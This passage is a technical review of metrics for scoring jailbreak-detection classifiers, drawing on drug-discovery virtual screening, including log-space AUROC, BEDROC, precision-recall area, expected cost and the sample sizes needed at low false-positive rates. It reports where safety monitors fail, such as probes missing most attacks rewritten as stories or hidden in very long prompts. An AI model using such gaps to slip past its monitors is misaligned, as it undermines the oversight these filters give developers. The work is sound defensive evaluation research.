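Half of the score comes from FPRs between 1% and 10%, which would be too high on real traffic for a filter that blocks users. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* system refused 0.05% of production traffic, which is below the bottom of the range. However, FPR on a test set can differ from FPR on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' harmless examples included prompts from OR-Bench, many of which look harmful or are borderline cases. They expected FPRs on this set to be significantly higher than in ordinary use, so a threshold with an FPR of 1% on the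 test might flag far fewer real conversations. FPRs of several percent are also realistic for a classifier that only refers suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. How far down the range should extend depends mostly on how many harmless examples are available.

### Scores over different ranges

A log-space AUROC means little without its range. Extending the upper limit adds the part of the curve where TPR is highest, and lowering the bottom limit adds the part where it is lowest. Classifiers A and B and random guessing would score as follows:

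| FPR range | Random guessing | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 1% | 0.002 | 0.800 | 0.506 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.021 | 0.804 | 0.637 |
| 0.1% to 100% | 0.145 | 0.829 | 0.722 |

A's score barely changes because its curve is almost flat. B's score rises by more than 0.2 from the top row to the bottom row, even though the classifier is the same.

The choice of FPR range can also reverse a ranking. Golkov, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning for Virtual Screening*, trained neural networks to predict which molecules act on a given protein. On one data set, a network trained with cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, scored 0.329 over FPRs from 0.1% to 100%, and a network trained to raise ordinary AUROC scored 0.333. Over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, the cross-entropy network scored higher, with 0.154 against 0.143.

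This is because, on a logarithmic axis, a third of the wider range lies above an FPR of 10%. The published scores imply that the AUROC-trained network had an average TPR of about 71% there, compared with 68% for the other network. Its lead came from FPRs at which no chemist would use it, since testing a tenth of a large library of molecules in the laboratory is too expensive.

### Origins in drug discovery

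Chemists had such a metric fifteen years before Cunningham and colleagues' post. In virtual screening, a program scores a large library of molecules by how likely each is to bind to a target protein, and a laboratory then tests the few with the highest scores. To evaluate a program, researchers mix known binders with decoys, which are molecules they presume not to bind, and see how many binders it ranks near the top. The binders correspond to harmful examples and the decoys to harmless ones.

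Michael Mysinger and Brian Shoichet, at the University of California, San Francisco, created the metric while testing a fast way to account for the energy a molecule needs to shed some of the water around it before it can bind to a protein. They needed to know whether the method moved binders to the very top of the list for 40 proteins. Mysinger's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Ligand Desolvation in Molecular Docking (How, Why, and With What?)*, describes LogAUC as a way to give more weight to binders found early.

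In *What is LogAUC?*, Mysinger and Shoichet (2010) started from plots already common in their field, which put FPR on a logarithmic axis. The area under such a curve is infinite in general, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero. They therefore cut the axis off at a lower limit $\lambda$, usually 0.001, and integrated from there to 1 by adding up trapezoids between the measured points. They then divided the result by the area under a perfect curve, $\log_{10}(1/\lambda)$. This is the formula for log-space AUROC given above, except for the upper limit and the trapezoids.

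An earlier measure, pROC, has no lower limit. Guo, Janet and colleagues (2021), in *DockStream*, a paper on docking software, define it as an average over binders:

$$\text{pROC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_{10}\frac{1}{\beta_i}$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the FPR at which the program finds binder $i$, the same quantity as $f_i$. The paper describes $n$ as the number of binders and decoys together, but its value of 0.434 for random selection is correct only if $n$ counts the binders alone. Each tenfold drop in $\beta_i$ adds 1 to the binder's contribution, without limit. A binder ranked above every decoy has a $\beta_i$ of zero and makes the whole average infinite, as the first example in the five-example test would.

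LogAUC is pROC with every $\beta_i$ below 0.001 raised to 0.001 and the result divided by 3, the number of factors of ten between 0.001 and 1. Mysinger and Shoichet saw the fixed range as the more important advantage. It makes scores easier to compare between libraries of different sizes, since a larger library can't score higher just because it has more decoys to rank below a binder.

### Subtracting the random score

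Random guessing has a LogAUC of 0.1446 over the range from 0.001 to 1. Mysinger and Shoichet subtracted this value to get an "adjusted LogAUC", in which random guessing scores zero, a perfect program scores about 0.855, and a program that ranks every binder last scores about −0.145.

The name doesn't always show whether the random score has been subtracted. *AtomNet* (Wallach, Dzamba and Heifets, 2015), a paper on a neural network that predicts binding, subtracts it and then uses "logAUC" and "adjusted-logAUC" interchangeably. The paper also attributes the equal weight of each factor of ten to its use of base-10 logarithms, although any base would give the same weights. Over the narrower range from 0.001 to 0.1, the random score is so small that subtracting it makes little difference.

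The adjusted score can be well above zero even when ordinary AUROC is worse than chance. Muniz and Nascimento (2017), in *Towards a critical evaluation of an empirical and volume-based solvation function*, ran the program DOCK 6 on 475 binders of the protein EGFR and about 16,000 decoys. Its AUROC was only 44%, but its adjusted LogAUC was 13.1 points above random. The program evidently ranked a good share of the binders near the top and many of the rest below most decoys. That ranking is useful to a laboratory that tests only the top of the list, but the laboratory would have discarded the program if it had looked only at AUROC.

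### A narrower range, and a training objective

Golkov and colleagues took FPRs of 0.001 to 0.1 as their main range, which removes the third of LogAUC that lies above 0.1. *Scaffold-Aware Generative Augmentation and Reranking for Enhanced Virtual Screening* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same range and cites Golkov and colleagues for it. Cunningham and colleagues chose the same limits for jailbreak detection, but their definition cites no source. Both fields need a summary of performance at low FPRs, and powers of ten are obvious limits, so they may well have arrived at the same range independently.

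Golkov and colleagues also trained networks to maximise LogAUC directly, on the grounds that it makes little sense to train for one goal and evaluate for another. The difficulty is that LogAUC depends only on the order of the scores. A tiny adjustment to a network usually leaves the order unchanged, so the metric gives no hint of which adjustments would help. They replaced the yes-or-no comparison between each binder and each non-binder with a smooth penalty, which grows as the binder's lead falls short of a chosen margin. They then weighted each pair by the width that the non-binder takes up on the logarithmic axis:

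$$w_j = \ln\!\left(\text{clip}\,\frac{j+1}{n}\right)-\ln\!\left(\text{clip}\,\frac{j}{n}\right)$$

Here $j$ is the non-binder's rank among all $n$ non-binders, and "clip" keeps the fractions between 0.001 and 1. Within these limits, the weight is about $1/j$. With 100,000 non-binders, the 100th has a weight of about 0.01 and the 10,000th about 0.0001. Those ranked above the 100th have no weight because their fractions are below 0.001.

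In the first attempts, all the scores fell to zero. To save time, the program estimated ranks from a lookup table, and the estimates shifted slightly with every change in a score. The network could therefore reduce its penalty by lowering the scores of non-binders, which moved them to ranks with smaller weights, without separating them any better from the binders. Golkov and colleagues fixed this by treating the weights as constants during each update.

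The new objective, which trains directly for the metric, beat cross-entropy on seven of nine data sets when the metric was measured over 0.001 to 0.1. In the best case, it raised the score from 0.390 to 0.466. It did clearly worse on the other two data sets, and on one of them the score fell from 0.339 to 0.238.

### An objection from the same field

*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* (2014), a drug discovery paper, disputes the case for such metrics and calls the usual complaint against AUROC "misinformed". It argues that the average AUROC over many proteins is a good guide to early performance, because the averaged curves nearly always have the same regular shape. It concedes that a single AUROC may mislead about the top of the list, because a curve can start badly and recover in the middle. AUROC also uses all of the data, which makes it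 statistically more reliable than metrics designed for the top of the list.

Coleman, Carchia and colleagues (2013) provide some support for this in *Ligand Pose and Orientational Sampling in Molecular Docking*. They tested a docking program on 102 proteins, with over 22,000 binders and 1.4 million decoys, and increased the number of orientations it tried for each molecule. The average adjusted LogAUC rose steadily from 13.1 to 17.4 points. The average AUROC also rose at every step, so they would have reached the same conclusion with either metric.

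Average AUROC and average adjusted LogAUC agree much less well in Muniz and Nascimento's tests. Over 37 proteins, their own program had an average AUROC of 69.8%, compared with 57.3% for DOCK 6. The average adjusted LogAUCs were 18.2 and 17.4, so DOCK 6 was nearly as good at the top of the list.

Even where the argument holds for averages, it helps little in choosing a jailbreak filter, because a developer usually compares a few classifiers on one or two test sets and doesn't have a hundred separate targets over which irregular curves could average out. The concession about single curves does apply, and the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested had irregular curves of this kind.

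## Other metrics for the same curve

Several other metrics that summarize an ROC curve as a number differ from log-space AUROC only in how much credit they assign for each harmful example. The credit depends on $f_i$, the lowest FPR at which the classifier flags that example. In ordinary AUROC the credit is $1-f_i$. In log-space AUROC it falls from 1 to 0 as $f_i$ rises from 0.1% to 10%.

In the earlier examples, classifier A catches 80% of harmful examples before its first false positive and can't tell the rest from harmless traffic, while classifier B's ROC curve starts at zero and climbs steeply. A third classifier, C, catches nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it. The log-space AUROCs of A, B and C are 0.80, 0.64 and 0.50. Ordinary AUROC ranks them in the opposite order, at 0.90, 0.91 and 0.99.

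### TPR at a fixed FPR

The simplest alternative is $\text{TPR}(f_0)$, the share of harmful examples that the classifier catches at a chosen FPR $f_0$. An example gets full credit if $f_i \le f_0$ and no credit otherwise. At an FPR of 0.1%, A scores 0.80, B scores 0.50 and C scores 0. At 2%, A still scores 0.80, but B scores 0.68 and C scores 1.00.

A developer with a fixed limit of 2% should therefore choose C, despite its low log-space score. But limits are rarely that firm, and the TPR at one limit doesn't show what the TPR would be at a slightly stricter one. The TPR estimate is also noisy, because it depends on a handful of harmless examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) sometimes used hard limits on FPR to compare cyberattack filters at Google DeepMind, but found the sudden jumps in the results too confusing.

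### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC keeps the linear axis of ordinary AUROC but stops at an upper limit $b$. Dividing by the width of the range gives an average TPR:

$$\frac{1}{b}\int_0^b \text{TPR}(f)\,df$$

An example's credit is $1-f_i/b$, or zero if $f_i$ exceeds $b$. Over FPRs from 0 to 10% ($b=0.1$), A averages 0.81 and B averages 0.72, so this metric correctly ranks A above B, which ordinary AUROC does not.

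Published values often follow a different scale. McClish, who proposed partial areas in 1989, standardised the raw area $S$ so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{S-b^2/2}{b-b^2/2}\right)$$

A's raw area is 0.081, its average TPR is 0.81 and its standardised score is 0.90. B's standardised score is 0.85. "Partial AUROC" in a paper can mean any of these three measures, so readers have to check which one it is.

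Within its range, partial AUROC has the same weakness as full AUROC. FPRs from 1% to 10% make up nine-tenths of the axis, so C averages 0.90 and beats A, although it catches nothing at any FPR below 1%. On the logarithmic axis, those FPRs make up only half of the range. Lowering $b$ to 1% fixes this case, with averages of 0.80 for A, 0.57 for B and zero for C. But the score then doesn't measure performance at FPRs above 1%, and nine-tenths of it comes from FPRs between 0.1% and 1%.

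### BEDROC and other early-recognition scores

Drug discovery has another family of metrics for the top of a ranked list. BEDROC, short for Boltzmann-enhanced discrimination of ROC, gives each binder a weight that decays exponentially with its rank. Clyde, Duan and Stevens (2020), in *Regression Enrichment Surfaces*, set out how it works. Let $x_i$ be the rank of positive example $i$ as a fraction of the whole list. The first step is to average the weights and divide by the average for a random ranking, which gives a quantity called robust initial enhancement (RIE):

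$$\text{RIE} = \frac{\frac{1}{P}\sum_i e^{-\alpha x_i}}{(1-e^{-\alpha})/\alpha}$$

BEDROC then rescales RIE to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{BEDROC} = \frac{\text{RIE}-\text{RIE}_{\min}}{\text{RIE}_{\max}-\text{RIE}_{\min}}, \qquad \text{RIE}_{\max}=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha R}}{R\,(1-e^{-\alpha})}$$

Here $R$ is the share of positives in the list, and $\text{RIE}_{\min}$ is $\text{RIE}_{\max}$ with $-\alpha$ in place of $\alpha$. Clyde, Duan and Stevens swap the maximum and minimum, so copying their formulas gives one minus the correct score.

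The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls. A common choice is 20, which puts about 80% of the total weight on the first 8% of the list. With this setting, when positives are rare, A scores 0.81, B 0.71 and C 0.82, so C narrowly comes first. With $\alpha = 100$, the scores are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.37, which puts A, B and C in the same order as log-space AUROC does.

The table compares the credit for one harmful example under five metrics, assuming for BEDROC that such examples are rare.

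| Metric | $f_i$ = 0.1% | $f_i$ = 1% | $f_i$ = 5% | $f_i$ = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.700 |
| Partial AUROC, 0 to 10% | 0.990 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 |
| BEDROC, $\alpha$ = 20 | 0.980 | 0.819 | 0.368 | 0.002 |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.151 | 0 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An example that moves from an $f_i$ of 1% to 0.1% gains 0.5 in log-space AUROC but only 0.16 in BEDROC, because the exponential curve is nearly flat near zero.

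BEDROC is also a poor fit for most jailbreak test sets because it ranks each positive among all examples, including the other positives. If half of the test set is harmful, the harmful examples fill the top of the ranking, and A and B both score above 0.999. The concentrated ROC curve avoids this dependence on the share of positives. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, describe it as an ROC curve with the FPR axis stretched by the function $(1-e^{-\alpha f})/(1-e^{-\alpha})$. Whatever the share of positives in the test set, the area under this curve equals the BEDROC score that would result if positives were rare. With their example value of 7 for $\alpha$, FPRs below 1% still take up only about 7% of the axis.

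Chemists often use a simpler metric, the enrichment factor, which is the share of all binders that appear in the top 1% of the list, divided by 1%. *TopU-LBVS* (Zhou, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a drug-screening benchmark with 40 decoys for every binder, uses it as the main metric and reports BEDROC and AUROC only in the appendix. On seven proteins, the average enrichment factor was 21.2 with random decoys and 5.5 with decoys that closely resembled binders, so the top 1% held about 21% and 5.5% of the binders, respectively. For its smallest test sets, the benchmark uses the top 10% instead, because the top 1% and 5% gave unstable results.

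### Precision-recall area

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, or TPR. The area under it is the average precision over all levels of recall. If $r$ is the share of the test set that is harmful, then

$$\text{PR area} = \int_0^1 \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot r}{\text{TPR}\cdot r+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-r)}\;d\,\text{TPR}$$

Each harmful example in effect contributes the precision at the threshold that just catches it. That precision is one half where the FPR equals $r/(1-r)$ times the TPR, so the share of harmful examples in the test set determines which part of the ROC curve matters. On a test set that is half harmful, precision falls to one half only where the classifier does no better than chance. In the earlier example of 100 harmful exchanges in a million, it falls to one half at an FPR of 0.008%.

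The effect on A, B and C is drastic. Their ROC curves are the same in every row.

| Harmful share of the test set | Random guessing | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.9889 | 0.9895 | 0.9924 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.808 | 0.611 | 0.309 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.367 | 0.005 |

On the test set where half the examples are harmful, C looks best and A and B nearly tie. On traffic where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, A is far ahead and C is almost worthless. When nine in ten examples are harmful, which is about the mix in the *CT0* test, even B beats A.

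A developer can correct for the mix by replacing the test set's base rate in the formula with an assumed one. With 1,000 examples of each kind and an assumed base rate of one in 10,000, each harmless example counts 9,999 times as much as each harmful one. A single harmless example with the top score would keep precision below 10% at every threshold, so the corrected area needs a very large number of harmless examples.

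Even with perfect data, the corrected area would sometimes rank classifiers differently from log-space AUROC. Suppose one classifier catches every harmful example at an FPR of exactly 0.1%, and another catches half with no false positives but ranks the other half below all harmless traffic. The first has a log-space AUROC of 1.00 and the second 0.50. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, their precision-recall areas are about 0.05 and 0.50, respectively. The second is the better filter if the FPR has to stay at 0.05%, but the first is better if 0.1% is acceptable.

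### The dispute over imbalanced data

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall plots are a better choice than ROC plots when negatives greatly outnumber positives. Their example is a classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%. Its precision is 60% on 10 positives and 10 negatives but falls to 33% on 5 positives and 15 negatives, while its TPR, FPR and accuracy stay the same. They think people who see a low FPR on an ROC plot wrongly conclude that most flags will be correct, and that plotting precision prevents this mistake.

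McDermott and colleagues dispute the stronger and very common claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is better than AUROC whenever data are imbalanced. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make it. Some authors complain that AUROC looks misleadingly high on imbalanced data. McDermott and colleagues reply that a comparison depends on whether the metric rewards the right improvements, not on how high the scores are.

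Their mathematical case starts from AUROC as one minus the average FPR at the harmful examples' scores. A similar average, with each FPR divided by a flag rate, gives precision-recall area:

$$\text{PR area}=1-(1-r)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{flag rate}}\right]$$

The flag rate is the share of all examples, harmful and harmless, that score above the threshold. It is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers the area under the precision-recall curve more. Correcting a misordered pair of neighbours therefore raises that area more when the pair scores higher, but it raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair ranks. On this view, the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes do the most harm, and class imbalance alone doesn't determine that.

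They also show that precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher rate of positives. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of one and 1% of the other were positive. At each step they made 15 small random reshufflings of the scores and kept the best one. When they chose by precision-recall area, the ranking improved for the first group and got worse for the second, but when they chose by AUROC, it improved for both. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar rates of positives and showed the expected bias where the rates differed more. A jailbreak filter might have the same problem with languages or subjects that attackers rarely use.

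McDermott and colleagues nevertheless recommend precision-recall area where false positives are the worse mistake and fairness is not at issue, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. A filter that blocks users is a similar case, so the two papers disagree less about this application than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier acknowledge a practical obstacle, which is that the test data should ideally have the same mix of positives and negatives as the real population, and that mix is usually unknown. Jailbreak test sets have a very different mix. Log-space AUROC also gives more weight to the top of the ranking, by the same amount on every test set.

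### F1 and accuracy

F1 and accuracy describe a single threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and accuracy is the share of all examples that the classifier gets right:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP}+\text{FP}+\text{FN}}, \qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{TP}+\text{TN}}{\text{all examples}}$$

TP and FP are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples the classifier flags, and FN and TN are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples it passes.

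F1 and accuracy both depend heavily on the mix of harmful and harmless exchanges. On a test set that is half harmful, at an FPR of 0.1%, filter A has an F1 of 0.89 and an accuracy of 90%, against 0.67 and 75% for filter B. At the same thresholds on a million exchanges with 100 harmful ones, F1 is 0.14 for A and 0.09 for B. Accuracy is 99.898% for A and 99.895% for B, both lower than the 99.990% for a filter that never flags anything.

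F1 does more harm when developers use it to choose a threshold. On the half-harmful test set, B's F1 peaks at an FPR of 11%, which would mean 110,000 false alarms in the million exchanges. With a realistic mix, the peak is at an FPR of about 0.001%. Developers can't use log-space AUROC to choose a threshold, so it can't mislead them in this way.

### The DET plot

A detection error tradeoff (DET) plot, which comes from speech research, redraws the ROC curve as the miss rate, $1-\text{TPR}$, against FPR, with both axes stretched by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. If the scores of harmful and harmless examples each follow a normal distribution, the plot is a straight line, so a bend is a sign that no assumption of normality will hold.

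The stretched FPR axis gives more room to FPRs from 0.1% to 10% than to those from 10% to 50%. At an FPR of 0.1%, A's miss rate is 20% and B's is 50%, a gap that is easy to see on the plot. The miss axis is stretched too, so it is easy to distinguish a filter that misses 1% of attacks from one that misses 0.1%. On an ROC plot where only the FPR axis is logarithmic, both would lie against the top edge.

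A DET plot is more useful for visual inspection than for summarising. The usual one-number summary is the equal error rate, the value at which the miss rate and the FPR are the same. It is 16.7% for A and 16.5% for B, so B is slightly better, but at a threshold that no filter would use.

### Expected cost

If a developer can put a price on each kind of mistake, the best classifier is the one with the lowest expected cost per exchange:

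$$\text{cost}=c_{\text{miss}}\,r\,(1-\text{TPR})+c_{\text{alarm}}\,(1-r)\,\text{FPR}$$

The table gives each classifier's total cost for a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. A false alarm counts as one unit, and each classifier uses the threshold that minimizes its total cost.

| Price of a miss | No filter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,800 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |
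| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 303,000 | 10,000 |

C is the best choice if a miss is more than about 500 times as bad as a false alarm, because it catches all 100 harmful exchanges with about 10,000 false alarms. Log-space AUROC, however, ranks C last. A ratio far above 500 doesn't seem unreasonable for misuse that could kill many people, and anyone who accepts such a ratio would do best to run C at an FPR of 1%. Developers who cap refusals at 0.1% implicitly reject that ratio, or they believe that users would abandon a product that refused so often. Any particular ratio is hard to defend, and a cap on refusals is much easier to agree on.

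Cost curves postpone the choice of a price. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe them as another alternative to the ROC plot. They combine the base rate and the two prices into one number between 0 and 1:

$$q=\frac{r\,c_{\text{miss}}}{r\,c_{\text{miss}}+(1-r)\,c_{\text{alarm}}}$$

The curve shows $q(1-\text{TPR})+(1-q)\,\text{FPR}$ for every $q$, so a reader can see which classifier has the lowest weighted error for any assumed base rate and any weighting of misses against false alarms. If the base rate is one in 10,000 and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, $q$ is about 0.09.

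### A weighted error for Gemini's filters

Kramár and colleagues used a version of expected cost to compare probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured an error rate $e_i$ on each of several data sets and took a weighted average:

$$\text{weighted error}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The error weights the miss rate on a set of attacks by 5, the FPR on harmless cybersecurity questions by 2, and the FPR on ordinary traffic by 50. Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise this error on validation data, and the error was then calculated on separate test data.

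The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the threshold depended on the ratio of their weights, 50 to 5. This ratio gives a $q$ of 1/11, as in the cost curve example above. With these weights, A has an error of 1.8%, B 4.2% and C 0.9%. With weights of 50 and 1, A has an error of 0.4%, B 1.1% and C 1.0%, so A now does better than C.

The real classifiers switched ranks in the same way. Kramár et al. first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised the weight to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. They published both sets of results. The rolling probe below is a 20-head version of the design that He et al. tested under the name RMAttn.

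| Classifier | Error with a miss weight of 5 | Error with a miss weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 2.04% (1st of 16) | 1.32% (8th of 15) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to classify | 2.21% (2nd) | 0.94% (4th) |
| Rolling attention probe, 20 heads | 2.74% (7th) | 0.87% (1st) |
| Plain attention probe | 3.53% (9th) | 0.94% (3rd) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gives a yes-or-no answer without an adjustable threshold, so its individual error rates were the same under both sets of weights. It fell seven places because the weights changed and the probes' thresholds changed with them. At a miss weight of 1, the 20-head probe flagged 0.11% of ordinary short prompts, down from 0.5%, but it missed 70% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

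A weighted average can also hide a severe failure on one kind of input. The plain attention probe came third at a miss weight of 1 although it missed 92% of attacks in very long prompts. The published totals are also hard to check. Applying the weights once to each of the nine error rates in the main results gives Gemini 2.5 Flash about 3.1%, not the published 2.04%, so some of those rates probably pool several data sets. According to the paper's text, one rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but that probe's error in the paper's results is 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's.

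Log-space AUROC would avoid disagreement about how to weight errors, but it doesn't take the threshold into account. It can't replace the weighted error here, because a prompted model that answers only yes or no has a single operating point and no curve. The weighted error also separates false alarms on ordinary traffic from false alarms on security questions, which annoy fewer people.

### Attack success rate at a fixed refusal rate

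In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers by setting each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, then counting how many stored jailbreaks got through. The test attacks were about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whom Anthropic had invited to break its defences, none of whom had contributed training data. An attack counted as successful if the classifier never flagged it and a language model, using a rubric, judged the answer harmful.

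If every attack would work without a filter, the attack success rate is $1-\text{TPR}$ at that threshold. It would be 20% for A, 50% for B and 100% for C. The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the smaller of two separate language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger. To compare complete systems, Cunningham and colleagues relied mainly on live red-teaming and counted serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

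Fixing the refusal rate makes the comparison fair and easy to understand, and it requires no labels for the harmless conversations. But the comparison uses TPR at a single point, at the very bottom of log-space AUROC's range, so a classifier that performs very well from 0.2% upwards could look useless. Classifiers with the same refusal rate on WildChat can also differ elsewhere; the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. An attack counts as stopped if it is flagged at any point in the answer, even after some of the harmful content has appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues say this may make the attack success rate too low.

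### What recent papers report

No single metric has become standard in jailbreak detection. Sharma et al. (2025) counted blocked jailbreaks under a cap on false positives. He et al. (2026) reported three metrics, including log-space AUROC, and Tehabsim et al. (2026) reported only the other two.

The published numbers are therefore often not comparable across papers. The 1.4% in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a share of attacks, while the 2.64% that Kramár and colleagues report for their chosen probe is an average in which false alarms on ordinary traffic have ten times the weight of misses. Each metric suits a different question:

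| Metric | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a harmful example outscore a harmless one? |
| Log-space AUROC | What is the average TPR if the tolerable FPR lies between 0.1% and 10%, with each factor of ten equally likely? |
| TPR at a fixed FPR | What share of attacks does the filter catch at a limit already chosen? |
| Partial AUROC | What is the average TPR if every FPR up to the limit is equally likely? |
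| BEDROC, enrichment factor | How many positives will someone find by checking only the top of a ranked list? |
| Precision-recall area | What share of flags is correct, averaged over recall, at a stated base rate? |
| F1, accuracy | How well does one threshold work on this particular mix of examples? |
| DET plot | At which error rates does one classifier beat another? |
| Expected cost | Which classifier and threshold do the least damage at stated prices and a stated base rate? |
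| Weighted error | How large is the average error when some kinds of traffic matter more than others? |
| Attack success rate at a fixed refusal rate | How many known attacks get through when every classifier refuses equally often? |

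## How much data the low false-positive region needs

A test set with $n$ harmless examples can produce only the FPRs 0, $1/n$, $2/n$ and so on. With 1,000 harmless examples, the lowest FPR above zero is 0.1%, and the threshold for an FPR of 1% depends on the ten or so with the highest scores and hardly at all on the other 990. Any metric that concentrates on low FPRs therefore makes little use of most of the harmless data.

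When the sample is very small, a count of false positives is clearer than a rate. *An Exploratory Pilot Analysis of Paired PD-L1 and Siglec-15 SPR Sensorgrams* (2026), a cancer study with ten healthy patients, sets its thresholds by allowing at most zero, one or two false positives. Unlike "an FPR of 0%", "no false positives in ten" includes the sample size, so readers can see how weak the evidence is.

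### What a measured FPR can establish

Suppose a filter flags none of $n$ harmless examples. If its true FPR is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A filter with no false alarms in 1,000 harmless examples could therefore still have an FPR of 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless exchanges.

The same calculation gives the smallest number of negatives that can support a claim about a given FPR. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) states this minimum as $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable FPR and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it. For an FPR of 0.1% and a risk of 5%, the minimum is 2,995 negatives. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest negative score has too high a risk of exceeding the acceptable FPR, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018)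 points out that any lower threshold is worse.

An FPR estimated from only a few false alarms is imprecise. Ten false alarms in 10,000 benign prompts give a measured FPR of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.05% to 0.18%.

Developers usually work in the other direction, by choosing a threshold to hit a target FPR. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, worked out how far the true FPR can then be from the target. If the threshold is at the $k$-th lowest of $n$ harmless scores, the probability that the true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ is at most

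$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{n-j}$$

When the threshold is set at the highest score, $k=n$ and the sum reduces to $(1-\alpha)^n$. With 1,000 negatives, the true FPR at this threshold lies between 0.003% and 0.37% in 95% of cases, a range that spans more than a factor of 100.

Tong and colleagues also tested the usual method on 1,000 generated data sets of 1,000 examples each, choosing a threshold on each one so that the measured FPR was at most 5%. The true FPR was below 5% for only about half of these thresholds, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. They instead choose the lowest threshold for which the sum above is at most 5%. With 10,000 negatives and a target FPR of 0.1%, this threshold flags at most four negatives, although flagging ten would match the target exactly.

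Estimating an FPR takes more data than setting an upper bound on it. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, calculated how many harmless files a test of antivirus software needs to measure the FPR to within 50% of its true value with 95% confidence. They arrived at about a million for FPRs between 0.001% and 0.1%, though only the lower end of that range needs so many. Their standard requires about 15 expected false positives. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, are stricter and doubt any TPR at a given FPR if the size of the test set times that FPR is below 100. The table applies each standard to the number of negatives.

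| FPR | Ceiling, if there are no false positives | Estimate within 50% | 100 expected false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 31,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 10 million |

Test sets that are too small tend to make a filter look better than it is. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* system had a refusal rate of 0.05% in production. If a filter's true FPR is 0.05%, a test with 1,000 negatives will show no false positives about 61% of the time. Berlin and Saxe saw this effect with their own malware detector, whose ROC curve looked better at low FPRs on a smaller sample than on 1.3 million files.

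Estimating the TPR takes fewer harmful examples, because the TPRs of interest are rarely close to zero. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 positives are enough to estimate a TPR of about 85% to within 8.5 percentage points.

### Is log-space AUROC really less noisy?

Cunningham and colleagues chose log-space AUROC partly because they considered the TPR at a single FPR too noisy, and He and colleagues gave the same reason. Classifier B from the earlier examples, whose TPR is $\text{FPR}^{0.1}$, offers a way to check this. Suppose there are unlimited harmful examples, so that all the noise comes from the choice of negatives. The standard deviations, in percentage points, are approximately:

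| Measure | 1,000 negatives | 10,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Log-space AUROC is much steadier than the TPR at 0.1%, but only slightly steadier than the TPR at 1%. Averaging over the whole range helps less than it would if the points on the curve were independent. If the sample includes one more harmless example with a very high score, the entire curve moves one step to the right. This shift has the largest effect at the low end of the range. With 1,000 negatives, a harmful example with an $f_i$ of 0.1% moves to 0.2% and loses 0.15 of its credit, while one at 1% moves to 1.1% and loses 0.02.

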